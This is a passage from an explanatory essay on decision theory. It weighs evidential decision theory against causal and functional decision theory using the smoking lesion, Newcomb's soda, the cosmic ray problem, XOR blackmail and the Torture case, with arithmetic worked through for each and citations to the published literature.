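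4. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if she would pay to settle a choice early when the timing of the decision makes no difference to what she gets.
5. So the evidential agent is dynamically inconsistent.

How much she would pay to commit to vanilla depends on what she expects to do if she stays free. If she expects to eat chocolate whichever soda she gets, committing gains her $1,000. But then eating chocolate would be no evidence about which soda she got, and the $900,000 figure would be wrong. If she expects to follow her soda as the other subjects did, she is equally likely to eat either flavour. Staying free is then worth $500,500, and she would pay up to $500 to commit. The argument therefore works only if the soda can influence the agent's reasoning.

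An evidentialist can reject the fourth premise because, as mentioned earlier, the two decisions carry different news. The LessWrong essay *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* develops this reply. If she is the only one who can commit in advance, the earlier subjects' record doesn't show what to expect of people who commit, and she can consistently choose vanilla. If all the subjects had committed in advance and the 90% record still held, committing to vanilla would also be bad news, so she should commit to chocolate. The reply works if only she can commit. If everyone had committed, a random assignment would have to match commitments people had already made, which would be a remarkable coincidence unless someone were predicting them.

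The same essay claims that chocolate eaters come out ahead over many plays, and that if the record were 99.9999% instead of 90%, a person who ate chocolate a million times would win the million dollars 999,999 times. This can't be right if the sodas are assigned at random. Someone who always ate chocolate would get the chocolate soda about half the time and average $1,000 less per play than someone who always ate vanilla.

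Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends, telling them the predictor was right 90% of the time. Three took one box, and all four settled on vanilla. He acknowledges that the sample is tiny, but takes the result as some evidence that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem needn't be following EDT.

### The tickle defence

Evidentialists have an older reply to the lesion case, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s and Ahmed defended in his 2014 book. The "tickle" is the craving that a person with the lesion feels. The argument goes:

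1. The lesion leads people to smoke by changing their desires or beliefs.
2. The agent knows her own desires and beliefs.
3. Once these are fixed, her choice depends on how she reasons from them, which the lesion doesn't affect.
4. So, given what she already knows about herself, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion.
5. EDT therefore tells her to smoke.

For example, suppose she notices a craving and concludes that she is 90% likely to have the lesion. Her chance of survival is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108. Acting on the craving gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so this chance is the same whether or not she smokes. Smoking is therefore worth $109,000 and refraining $108,000.

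The defence fails if the lesion affects the agent's decision rule. Eells and Ahmed both argue that the lesion doesn't, in passages quoted in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026). According to Eells, a common cause can change a rational person's probabilities and desires, but not which rule she uses, because her rationality determines the rule. Ahmed points out that a realistic lesion would also produce extra smokers among people who had never heard of the correlation. CDT and EDT give such people the same advice, so the lesion can't make them smoke by affecting which of the two theories they follow.

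*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* objects that the tickle defence changes the problem. In the original problem the gene makes people choose gum, but in the defence it only makes them feel an urge to chew it. Ahmed, as Neal reports, partly agrees. He thinks that the case of someone who can detect the tickle can't be used to test which decision theory is right. This protects EDT from the objection, but it also means that EDT gets no support from recommending smoking.

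MIRI's writers thought the defence had a drawback. Yudkowsky notes that its proponents believed it also leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares say the same of Eells's version. Eells had extended the defence to cover what the agent knows about her own deliberation. In his version, as she becomes aware of which way she is leaning, her act provides less and less evidence about the prediction.

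Whether an evidentialist who uses the tickle defence must take both boxes depends on what the predictor knows. Neal discusses a contestant whom the predictor has asked only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She knows that nearly all philosophy graduate students take both boxes, so she can infer that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Her choice gives her no further evidence about what it contains, so EDT tells her to take both. But if the predictor simulates her reasoning to its conclusion, her choice gives her evidence of what the simulation concluded that she can't get from knowing her initial desires and beliefs. An evidentialist can therefore use the simple tickle defence to justify smoking and still take one box against this kind of predictor, as long as she doesn't accept Eells's extension of the defence.

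### Where the correlation comes from

Yudkowsky and Soares then withdraw much of the objection. They agree with Eells that a problem about agents who don't know their own desires is contrived, and add that the problem is more unfair to EDT than people generally suppose. If the agent lives among other evidential agents, none of them smoke, so smoking has no correlation with the lesion and the probabilities she is given are false. For those probabilities to be true, she would have to live among people who decide in some other way, and not know that she differs from them.

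They conclude that the smoking lesion problem is "badly confused", that EDT can "rightfully claim abuse", and that philosophers should abandon the problem. They say they included it only for its historical significance, and they base their argument against EDT on XOR blackmail instead. But their abstract lists the smoking lesion among the problems in which FDT achieves more utility than EDT. That claim is true only if the EDT agent has the inaccurate beliefs that they say make the problem unfair.

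A commenter on *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* made the same objection to Newcomb's Soda. If many earlier subjects had used a decision theory to choose, their choices wouldn't have followed their sodas, and there would be no 90% record. An agent who reasons her way to a flavour must therefore be unusual, and the record doesn't apply to her. The essay's author replied that the sodas might influence which decision theory people find convincing. This is possible, but Yudkowsky's description mentions only a desire for ice cream.

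### Robots that don't know what they want

Demski agreed that the classic problem is ill-posed, and tried to repair it in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. He imagines robots in which one component holds beliefs and another chooses acts. Only the component that chooses has access to the robot's utility function, and the component that holds beliefs can't observe the process of choosing. A robot can therefore learn its utility function only from its acts, which rules out the tickle defence.

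Half the robots value smoking at 10 and the other half at −1. A hunter has a list of the serial numbers of the robots that like smoking, and destroys all of those robots whether or not they smoke. All robots value being destroyed at −100. On rare occasions they act at random, so neither smoking nor abstaining has probability zero.

If smoke-loving EDT robots smoked only at random, smoking would be no evidence of anything, so they would all prefer to smoke. If they all smoked, smoking would mean certain destruction, so they would all prefer to refrain. They settle on smoking 1.5 times as often as the random rate. A robot that smokes is then 60% likely to be a smoke-lover, compared with about 50% for one that refrains. For a smoke-lover, smoking is worth −0.6 × 100 + 10 = −50 and refraining is worth −0.5 × 100 = −50, so the smoke-lover is indifferent. At this rate, nearly all the smoke-lovers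 refrain and are destroyed anyway. Smoke-lovers that follow causal decision theory smoke and end up with −90 instead of −100.

This avoids the flaw in the original, because the correlation comes from the evidential robots' own behaviour and their beliefs are accurate. Demski adds that updateless EDT does no better, because deciding from an earlier standpoint, with less information, would not help.

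A commenter replied with a case in which the same ignorance hurts a causal agent. Smoking pleases a smoke-lover but later makes it ill, so smoking is worth 10 if the hunter destroys the robot first and −90 if he doesn't. Refraining is worth 0, and the robots don't mind being destroyed. The other type values smoking at −100, so only smoke-lovers would choose to smoke. An evidential smoke-lover infers that if it smokes, it is a smoke-lover and will be destroyed before it gets ill, so it values smoking at 10 and smokes. A causal smoke-lover keeps its initial 50% probability of being destroyed first and gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so it refrains and misses out on the 10.

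Another commenter defended the causal answer with the example of a magic sword that rewards good people and afflicts evil ones with lifelong itching. Someone who can't tell which she is, and knows only the general proportions of good and evil people, seems right to leave the sword alone. Demski still thought that an agent should be able to learn what she wants from her act without supposing that the act controls what she wants. He suggested a rule that combined the two, but considered it too ad hoc.

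The commenter who devised the counterexample blamed the way the robots calculate. A smoke-lover assigns some probability to being the other type, but evaluates that possibility with a smoke-lover's utilities. If it evaluated each possibility with the utilities it would have as that type, its act would carry no hidden information about its preferences. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal model of the lesion, the agent also uses one utility function while unsure whether it is hers. Examples of this kind are therefore poor evidence for either theory until someone explains why a sensible agent would calculate this way.

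### When the lesion affects the decision theory

Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, thinks that Eells and Ahmed were too quick to rule out a lesion that affects the agent's decision rule. He notes that many people reason badly about decision theory for decades, so Eells can't assume that everyone has settled on the right rule. He answers Ahmed with a story in which everyone wants to smoke and believes, at first wrongly, that smoking has a non-causal correlation with cancer. Some smoke and others don't. Researchers later discover a real correlation, and a trial that assigns smoking at random shows that it isn't causal. Since smokers and non-smokers have the same desires and beliefs, the lesion must be affecting how they decide.

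In this story no craving gives the agent advance warning, so EDT seems to recommend that she refrain. Neal thinks she should still smoke. He asks the reader to imagine noticing that people who seem rational get cancer more often than people who seem irrational, and suggests that nobody would try to avoid cancer by doing something they considered irrational. The comparison is persuasive to anyone who already thinks smoking is the rational choice, but an evidentialist in this situation might not think so. Neal also doesn't consider that she may know which decision rule she follows. If she does, her choice gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion, and she can smoke for the same reason as in the ordinary tickle defence, so Neal's case is a problem for EDT only if people don't know how they decide.

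In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) includes the agent's decision theory and beliefs as separate variables in a causal model of the smoking lesion. In his basic model, the lesion affects neither. If everyone follows EDT or CDT, their theories and beliefs then fully determine whether they smoke, so the lesion has no effect on smoking. A correlation between the lesion and smoking therefore requires some people who follow neither theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares had already conceded.

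Sjölander then compares the theories by asking which one a policy-maker should get the whole population to follow. He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT if the agents' beliefs are correct and their decision theory affects their welfare only through their acts. In the lesion case, if everyone followed CDT, they would all smoke and each gain $1,000, with no more cancer than before. But the beliefs he counts as correct for evidential agents describe the correlation in the existing population, which is out of date once everyone follows EDT. His proof therefore shows that EDT does worse when its followers rely on statistics about people who decide differently, so it doesn't answer the charge of unfairness.

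By the same measure, EDT beats CDT in Newcomb's problem with the usual payoffs if moving people from CDT to EDT lowers by more than 0.001 the chance that the predictor expects them to take both boxes. Teaching people a decision theory can change what a predictor expects of them but not whether they were born with a lesion. Sjölander thus uses only ordinary causes to reach a distinction much like FDT's, by intervening on the agent's decision theory instead of her act.

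## Does XOR blackmail show that evidential decision theory can be exploited?

After setting the smoking lesion aside, Yudkowsky and Soares looked for cases in which an evidential agent chooses badly even though she knows what she wants and has accurate beliefs. They think this happens because she keeps too many correlations when she imagines acting differently, whereas a causal agent keeps too few. One of their two examples is a choice between $1 and $100. In the other, XOR blackmail, she pays $1,000 for nothing in response to a letter.

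### The cosmic ray problem

An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If that happens, she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up.

Suppose she is almost certain that she will take the $1. If she takes the $100, a ray has almost certainly struck her, and she will lose $900 overall. Taking the $1 is better news, so she takes it. Her beliefs are then correct, because she takes the $100 only when a ray strikes.

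Evidentialists answer the problem of acts with probability zero by saying that nobody should be completely certain what she will do. The example includes the ray to block this defence, and it shows that a little uncertainty may not be enough. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, had already used a similar case to argue against conditioning. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent, Soares adds that one could control an evidential agent by telling her facts like this about herself. A causal or FDT agent who heard the same thing would take the $100 and prove it false.

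But an agent who starts out almost certain that she will take the $100 does take it, because for her taking the $1 would be evidence of a ray and so of losing $999. Her beliefs are correct too. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, an evidential agent takes the $1 only if her initial probability of being disposed to take the $100 is below about nine in a million. Someone who wants money and hasn't yet decided has no reason to be that sure she will take the $1. A long record of taking the $1 might make her that sure, but we would still have to explain how the record began.

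She could also avoid the problem by conditioning on her decision instead of her movement, if the ray strikes between the two. So the example shows that EDT allows a harmful belief to confirm itself, but it doesn't show why an evidential agent would form that belief.

### The termite letter

XOR blackmail needs no odd starting belief. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. He also predicts what she would do if she received a certain letter from him. In it, he explains that he has sent it if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

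- She has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 when she gets the letter.
- She has termites, and she will not pay when she gets the letter.

("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", the logical term for exactly one of two statements being true.) If the predictor never makes a mistake, there are four possibilities:

| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000,000 |
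| No termites | Letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

If the letter arrives, the evidential agent pays. Conditional on paying, she has no termites and loses $1,000, while conditional on refusing, she has termites and loses $1,000,000.

Before any letter arrives, the comparison comes out the other way. If the chance of termites is 1%, the expected losses are:

- Pay if a letter comes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990
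- Refuse if a letter comes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Being willing to pay affects the cases in which the letter arrives, but not how likely termites are. A predictor who tried this on 100 evidential agents could expect to collect $99,000 from the 99 whose houses had no termites. Someone who reliably refuses to pay gets the letter only when her house has termites, so for her it is a free and accurate warning.

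Soares and Fallenstein, who both worked at MIRI, presented the original version as "Evidential Blackmail". An AI system that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has read its source code sends a message on the same terms as the termite letter and asks for $100 million. The system pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. Before any message arrives, the expected cost of its willingness to pay is $99.6 million, while the expected cost of the scandal is only $600,000.

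Soares and Levinstein (2017) used the termite version in *Cheating Death in Damascus* and called it XOR Blackmail. They preferred it to the smoking lesion because the agent can know her own desires and the tickle defence still doesn't apply. They write that EDT "treats spurious correlations as decision-relevant", while CDT makes the opposite mistake. The argument reached a wider philosophical audience through the version of the paper in *The Journal of Philosophy* (Levinstein and Soares 2020). Yudkowsky has objected to the name because this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor threatens no harm and had nothing to do with the termites.

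### Two reasons for refusing

A causal agent refuses because paying can't affect whether she has termites. Whatever probability p she gives to having termites after reading the letter, her expected loss is p × $1,000,000 if she refuses and $1,000 more if she pays.

On reading the letter, an FDT agent considers what would happen if her decision function output "pay" and what would happen if it output "refuse". The output affects when the predictor sends the letter but not how likely termites are. Her expected loss is $10,990 if she pays and $10,000 if she refuses, so she refuses.

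The causal agent and the FDT agent both refuse to pay after receiving the letter, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The causal agent says she would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have lost $1,001,000. In that case the predictor would have made a mistake, which he never does. The FDT agent says the predictor would have foreseen the payment and not sent the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares think the causal agent is making the same error that leads her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

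### Self-knowledge and ratifiability

In the smoking lesion case, an agent who notices her craving learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking. This defence of evidential decision theory doesn't work for the termite letter if the predictor is infallible. Since the letter is true, she must have termites if she refuses to pay, whatever else she knows about herself.

The predictor need not be perfect for the evidential agent to pay. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whether or not she has termites. Given the letter, she has about a 0.01% chance of termites if she pays and a 50% chance if she refuses, so her expected losses are $1,102 and $500,000 respectively. In the exchange that MIRI published, Soares suggests that even 51% accuracy might be enough if termites cost sufficiently more than the payment. With the figures used here, the agent pays once accuracy exceeds about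 51.3%.

These calculations assume that she can't work out the prediction herself. If she can, as with a crude predictor in Newcomb's problem, she can already infer from the letter whether she has termites, and EDT no longer recommends paying.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that ratifiability doesn't help either, because the agent pays even if she knows she is going to pay. This is right if she treats changing her mind as evidence about termites, since refusing would still mean that she has them. But in Skyrms's version of ratifiability, she holds the probability of termites fixed while she compares the acts. If she has decided to pay, she has no termites, and switching to refusal would save her $1,000. If she has decided to refuse, she has termites, and switching to paying would cost her another $1,000. Refusing is therefore the only ratifiable option. An evidentialist who adopts this version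 refuses to pay, but she must then also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Under the simple formula, the only way to stop the agent from paying is to make her certain that she won't. Yudkowsky and Soares borrow the philosopher James Joyce's complaint that EDT can't be the correct theory of rational choice if it does well only when someone else has identified the best act and convinced the agent that she will choose it.

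### Updating on the letter

Imagine 10,000 homeowners who would pay and 10,000 who would refuse. About 100 people in each group have termites. The predictor sends letters to the 9,900 payers who don't have termites and the 100 refusers who do. Paying is uncorrelated with having termites in the whole population, but the way the predictor selects recipients creates a perfect negative correlation among people who receive letters.

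An agent who follows updateless EDT relies on her beliefs before the letter, when this correlation doesn't yet exist, so she refuses.

XOR blackmail therefore doesn't show that conditioning is a mistake in itself. The evidential agent pays because she updates on the letter and then conditions on her act, and changing either step would stop her from paying. The cosmic ray problem tests conditioning alone, because the agent has no observation to set aside, but it depends on her strange initial belief.

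### Is it a mistake to pay?

An evidentialist who updates can reply that paying is right once the letter has arrived, because recipients who pay lose $1,000 and recipients who refuse lose $1,000,000. One-boxers appeal to results in the same way in Newcomb's problem.

Schwarz rejects arguments of this kind unless the people being compared face the same choice. He imagines a dinner at which causal theorists choose from a five-star menu and evidentialists choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better because they have better options, not because they choose better. Similarly, the people who pay the predictor already had sound houses. A causal theorist can consistently make this objection, but a one-boxer can't make it so easily, because the people who take one box in Newcomb's problem already had a full box in front of them.

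MIRI's writers avoid the inconsistency by counting everyone who might have received a letter. Refusers then come out $990 ahead on average, and one-boxers still do better than two-boxers. Soares's correspondent objected that refusing may be the best strategy at the start, but paying is best for someone who has the letter. Soares answers that paying has no effect on the termites and amounts to burning $1,000. On its own, this answer would equally support taking both boxes, so he also needs his further claim that the agent should not update on having received the letter.

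*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a LessWrong essay, gives a general reason to resist that claim. It argues that an agent may commit herself to a policy for future acts that she wouldn't endorse without the commitment. In the termite letter case, an evidential agent who hears of the scheme early enough should therefore commit to refusing, but one who has made no commitment should pay.

A drawback of this position is that she will want protection from her own later choices. If she can't bind herself, she would pay up to $990 to have someone destroy the predictor's letters before she reads them. An evidentialist can accept this as a sensible precaution, but Yudkowsky and Soares found the same pattern alarming when an evidential agent paid for a blindfold.

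Even if EDT loses money to a clever opponent, that doesn't by itself favour CDT. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes two scenarios in which a causal agent voluntarily loses money, one of them with a single choice. A reader's comment on *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail problem* is too quick to dismiss the termite case on the ground that an attacker could single out the followers of any theory. The predictor responds to whether the agent would pay, not to the theory that leads her to do so, which makes the problem fair by MIRI's standard.

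### Could the agent be a simulation?

The predictor might make his prediction by simulating the agent as she reads the letter. The simulation would be useless if she could tell she was in it, so an agent reading the letter can't be sure she is the real homeowner. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, argues that this uncertainty makes an agent's reasoning "more updateless", because she no longer knows her position in the problem.

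Whether she pays depends on how she forms beliefs about whether she is the real homeowner or a simulated one. Suppose the predictor always runs one simulation, and the simulated agent cares about the real homeowner's money. On one view, reading the letter rules out only possibilities in which nobody reads it. Since the simulated agent always reads it, the chance of termites stays at 1% whatever she does. Her expected loss is $10,990 if she pays and $10,000 if she refuses, so she refuses.

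On another view, she should give more weight to possibilities that contain more readers of the letter. If she pays, there are two readers when the house is sound and one when it has termites. If she refuses, the numbers are reversed. Her chance of termites is then about 0.5% if she pays and 2% if she refuses. The expected losses are about $6,020 and $19,800, so she still pays. Simulation therefore keeps EDT from being exploited only on the first view, and it does not help if the predictor can reason about her without simulating her.

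In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explore the same idea for causal decision theory. They look for reasonable beliefs about being in a simulation that would lead a causal agent to follow the policy that would be best to choose in advance, such as taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

### A case without a predictor

In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think that XOR blackmail supports the charge against EDT but that their own case, Torture, supports it better. John's captors toss a fair coin. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, a light flashes in each of two rounds. It is green with 90% probability if the coin landed heads, and red with 90% probability if it landed tails. Whenever John sees red, he can pay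 $1 to rig the light so that it flashes red in any later round. The captors then erase his memory of the choice. He is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red, and he now sees red.

If John doesn't pay, he should think he is 90% likely to face torture. If he pays, the two lights must be either red and red or green and red. If they are red and red, the second light adds no evidence, and the chance of torture is 90%. If they are green and red, they cancel out, and the chance is 50%. Since John doesn't know which round he is in, his estimate falls between the two. Paying therefore lowers his estimate, so EDT recommends paying, although the coin has already landed.

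This reasoning is open to the same dispute about self-location as the simulation argument. Some philosophers hold that John learns from seeing red only that he sees red at least once. If so, his estimate is about 84% whether or not he pays, and under EDT he should keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by adding another coin toss to decide whether the bright or the dim light comes first. John then never has the same experience twice, and they say that all the major views agree on the result. If he sees a dim red light, his chance of torture is about 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't, so an evidential agent will give up a dollar or two for the lower chance.

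Yet the captors torture half of the prisoners who would pay and half of those who wouldn't. The estimate falls only because payers see more red lights, so each red light is weaker evidence of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns people the day before a migraine and, for an extra fee, sends them false warnings too. Nobody should buy false warnings to make the real ones less worrying. EDT wouldn't recommend buying them in advance either, but a person who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that she had bought them. Similarly, John pays now because paying is evidence that he may have paid before.

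Torture has several advantages over earlier cases. It needs no exotic predictor, since John only has to know that he will act the same way twice, and he tampers directly with his own source of news. In an earlier case by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, a predictor foresees whether bets will win, and the evidential agent loses only over the long run. In Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, an evidential agent is sure to end up poorer than a causal one, but Isaacs and Levinstein object that the two agents have different expectations about their own choices and so face different problems. The tickle defence doesn't help John, because the relevant evidence is what he actually chooses. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly stop him from paying, but they reject such requirements because these sometimes forbid every option.

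The Torture case also weakens the reply that paying works for the people who face the choice. People who pay after receiving the termite letter do lose less than those who refuse. But in the original version of Torture, about 84% of the prisoners who see red at least once are tortured, whether they pay or not. An evidentialist can cite the lower rate of torture per red light among those who pay, but no group of prisoners does better by paying.

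Evidentialists do not seem to have published a reply to this case. Ahmed argued in 2021 that "ostrich-like" behaviour should mean manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill to believe that everything is fine. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that EDT doesn't recommend such pills, but this doesn't justify John's payment. Updateless EDT recommends not paying, because before John sees any light, his chance of torture is 50% under either policy, and paying only costs him money. An evidentialist who insists on updating has to explain why John should pay to lower his estimate of the chance of torture when people who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't.
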